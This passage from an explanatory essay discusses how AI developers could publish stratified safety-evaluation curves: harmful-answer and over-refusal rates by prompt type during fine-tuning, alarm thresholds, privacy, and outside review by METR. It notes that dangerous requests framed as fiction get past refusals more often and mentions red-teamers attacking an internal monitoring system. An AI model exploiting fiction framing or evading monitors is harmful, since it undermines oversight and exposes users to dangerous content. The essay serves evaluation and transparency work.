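| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 400 | 12% | 20.0% | 13.0% | 8.0% | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| Dangerous requests, plainly worded | 400 | 4% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Dangerous requests, framed as fiction | 200 | 8% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Average over all 2,000 prompts | | | 8.9% | 6.0% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
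| Worst stratum (rate ÷ allowed rate) | | | Sound harmful (1.7) | Sound harmful (1.1) | Fiction (1.3) | Sound harmful (0.8) | Sound harmful (0.7) |

Over the first 200 steps, the average failure rate halves. The model makes 98 fewer needless refusals but gives eight more harmful answers. This increase isn't visible in the average, but it is in the fiction row, where harmful answers double from 10 to 20.

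Under the plan, an alarm goes off when a stratum's failure rate rises by more than 1.96 standard errors. On the fiction prompts, 14 answers have changed from safe to harmful and four from harmful to safe. The paired standard error is 2.1 points, so the five-point rise is about 2.4 standard errors and sets off the alarm. With four strata and three later checkpoints, this threshold would produce about 0.3 false alarms per run if nothing had changed, which is enough to justify a retest. The team samples new answers from both checkpoints, and the failure rate again rises, from 5.0% to 10.5%, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

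The team then checks the grader against a sample of fiction answers labelled by people. The grader catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. Correcting for these errors gives a rise from 3.4% to 9.1%, slightly larger than the one in the table. Grading errors therefore don't explain the alarm, unless training has changed the error rates.

According to the log, the team reads the failures and finds preference pairs in which the higher-rated answer goes along with a dangerous story. It removes those pairs and resumes training from step 100. When the rerun reaches step 200, the fiction rate is back at 5.0%, but the average is 4.5%, slightly worse than in the first run. Anyone who saw only the averages would conclude that the repair had done nothing.

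At step 300 every rate is below its limit, but the plan also requires the upper end of each 95% interval to be below the limit before release. The first three strata pass, with upper ends of 4.0%, 11.1% and 3.2%. The fiction stratum has nine failures in 200 prompts and an interval of 2.4% to 8.3%, so it does not pass its limit of 8%. Its observed rate of 4.5% is little more than half the limit, but 200 prompts are too few to rule out a rate above 8%.

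The team had kept back another 600 fiction prompts. People read all 600 answers and found 30 harmful ones, a rate of 5.0% with an interval from 3.5% to 7.0%, and the model passed. Publishing the earlier interval had shown the team and its readers that the original stratum was too small to support a release. Omitting that row, on the common objection that small strata are too noisy to publish, would have hidden both the alarm and the weakness of the evidence.

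### What publication could give away

An attacker who read this record would learn that requests disguised as fiction succeed more often than plainly worded ones. The risk depends on which checkpoint the numbers describe. Nobody outside the laboratory can use the abandoned step 200, so its 10% is fairly safe to publish. The 5.0% for the released model is more sensitive. The developer could report it under a broader name, such as "disguised requests", or wait until an added safeguard blocks most of those answers. Curves that show how well a model performs dangerous tasks are better shared with a reviewer than published, since an attacker could use them to choose which model to steal or misuse.

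Competitors could also learn from the record. Step numbers reveal the length of a run, and the alarm log describes changes to the data. Plotting each score against the percentage of the run completed would hide the length, and the team could write "removed 2% of preference pairs" in the log without explaining how it found them. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives both kinds of reason for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute or training, is commercially sensitive. Both concerns are reasonable, but a refusal rate for fictional prompts reveals much less about how to build a better model than a capability curve does.

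Prompts from real users raise a privacy problem as well. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* suggests differential privacy, which adds random noise to published results so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person in the test set. In the simplest version, if each person supplies one prompt, the noise added to a failure rate on n prompts has a standard deviation of

√2 / (nε),

where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. With 200 prompts and ε = 1, the noise is a tolerable 0.7 points. But if the same prompts appear at 50 checkpoints and the guarantee has to cover the whole curve, the noise at each point is 50 times as large, or 35 points. Better methods add less, but the technique suits a single table far more than a long curve. Rewriting users' prompts to remove personal details is more practical.

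Published strata may also become targets. A developer who knows that customers and journalists will look at the fiction row has a reason to train on fictional prompts until that row looks good. This training may make the model actually safer on fiction, but it is a problem if the model learns only the style of the test prompts, or if the developer neglects disguises that nobody reports.

Keeping the prompts private makes it harder to train on them directly, and a hidden companion stratum can show how well the improvement generalizes. If the failure rate falls from 10% to 2% on the reported fiction prompts but only from 10% to 8% on fiction prompts by other writers, most of the gain is specific to the reported prompts. However, outsiders can't judge the quality of private prompts. To give them a sample, a developer could publish a random tenth of the prompts after each run and write replacements,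 scoring the old and new sets together once so that the curve can continue.

A laboratory could protect more information by publishing only whether each stratum stayed below its limit, but this would tell readers least when a result is close to the limit. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives an example from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

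In the invented run, a laboratory could have truthfully reported the observed fiction rate at step 300 as "below 8%", even though the data could not rule out 8.3%. A laboratory that wants to publish less should round the interval instead of dropping it. An attacker learns hardly anything more from "between 2% and 9%" than from "below 8%", and readers can see that the question is still open.

### Outside reviewers with fuller access

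Another way to protect sensitive details is to show the full record to an outside reviewer, who then tells the public whether the published part is accurate. METR's work with Anthropic is useful evidence of how effective this arrangement can be, but the reviews concern misalignment and the automation of AI research, so they don't test whether a reviewer would catch a problem in a fine-tuning curve.

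The terms have varied. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks and ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary for the system card.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

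Anthropic gave METR a private version of its Risk Report and a lot of other unpublished data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which METR published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is some evidence in favour of outside access, because METR could still publish this concern after seeing the private material.

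METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits more clearly. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about 15 interviews, studied internal data, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could accelerate other developers.

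METR could at least say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence that METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check the central estimate, and METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. A laboratory might withhold scores from intermediate checkpoints for the same reasons, especially for difficult mathematics or coding.

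*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. The equivalent for stratified curves would be a developer removing a stratum halfway through a run. Publishing a hash of the plan before the run would let the reviewer prove that the plan had included the stratum.

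Independence is also a difficulty. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the models for its analysis. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic announced better terms in October 2026, which give METR roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that Anthropic gave up its veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. None of those examples would cover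 a failure rate for fictional requests, so these terms would suit stratified curves much better than the broad redaction rights in the November assessment.

A reviewer of stratified curves would need the hashed plan, the label for every answer and permission to run new prompts on saved checkpoints. The reviewer can use the labels to check the arithmetic, and new prompts can reveal a stratum the developer never thought to include. According to METR, hands-on testing exposed several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks attacking.

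Reviews on the scale of the November assessment take too much work to repeat for every fine-tuning run. A reviewer could instead receive the plan and checkpoints for every run and choose a few runs at random to examine in full. The developer would not know in advance which ones, so it would have a reason to keep honest records for all of them.
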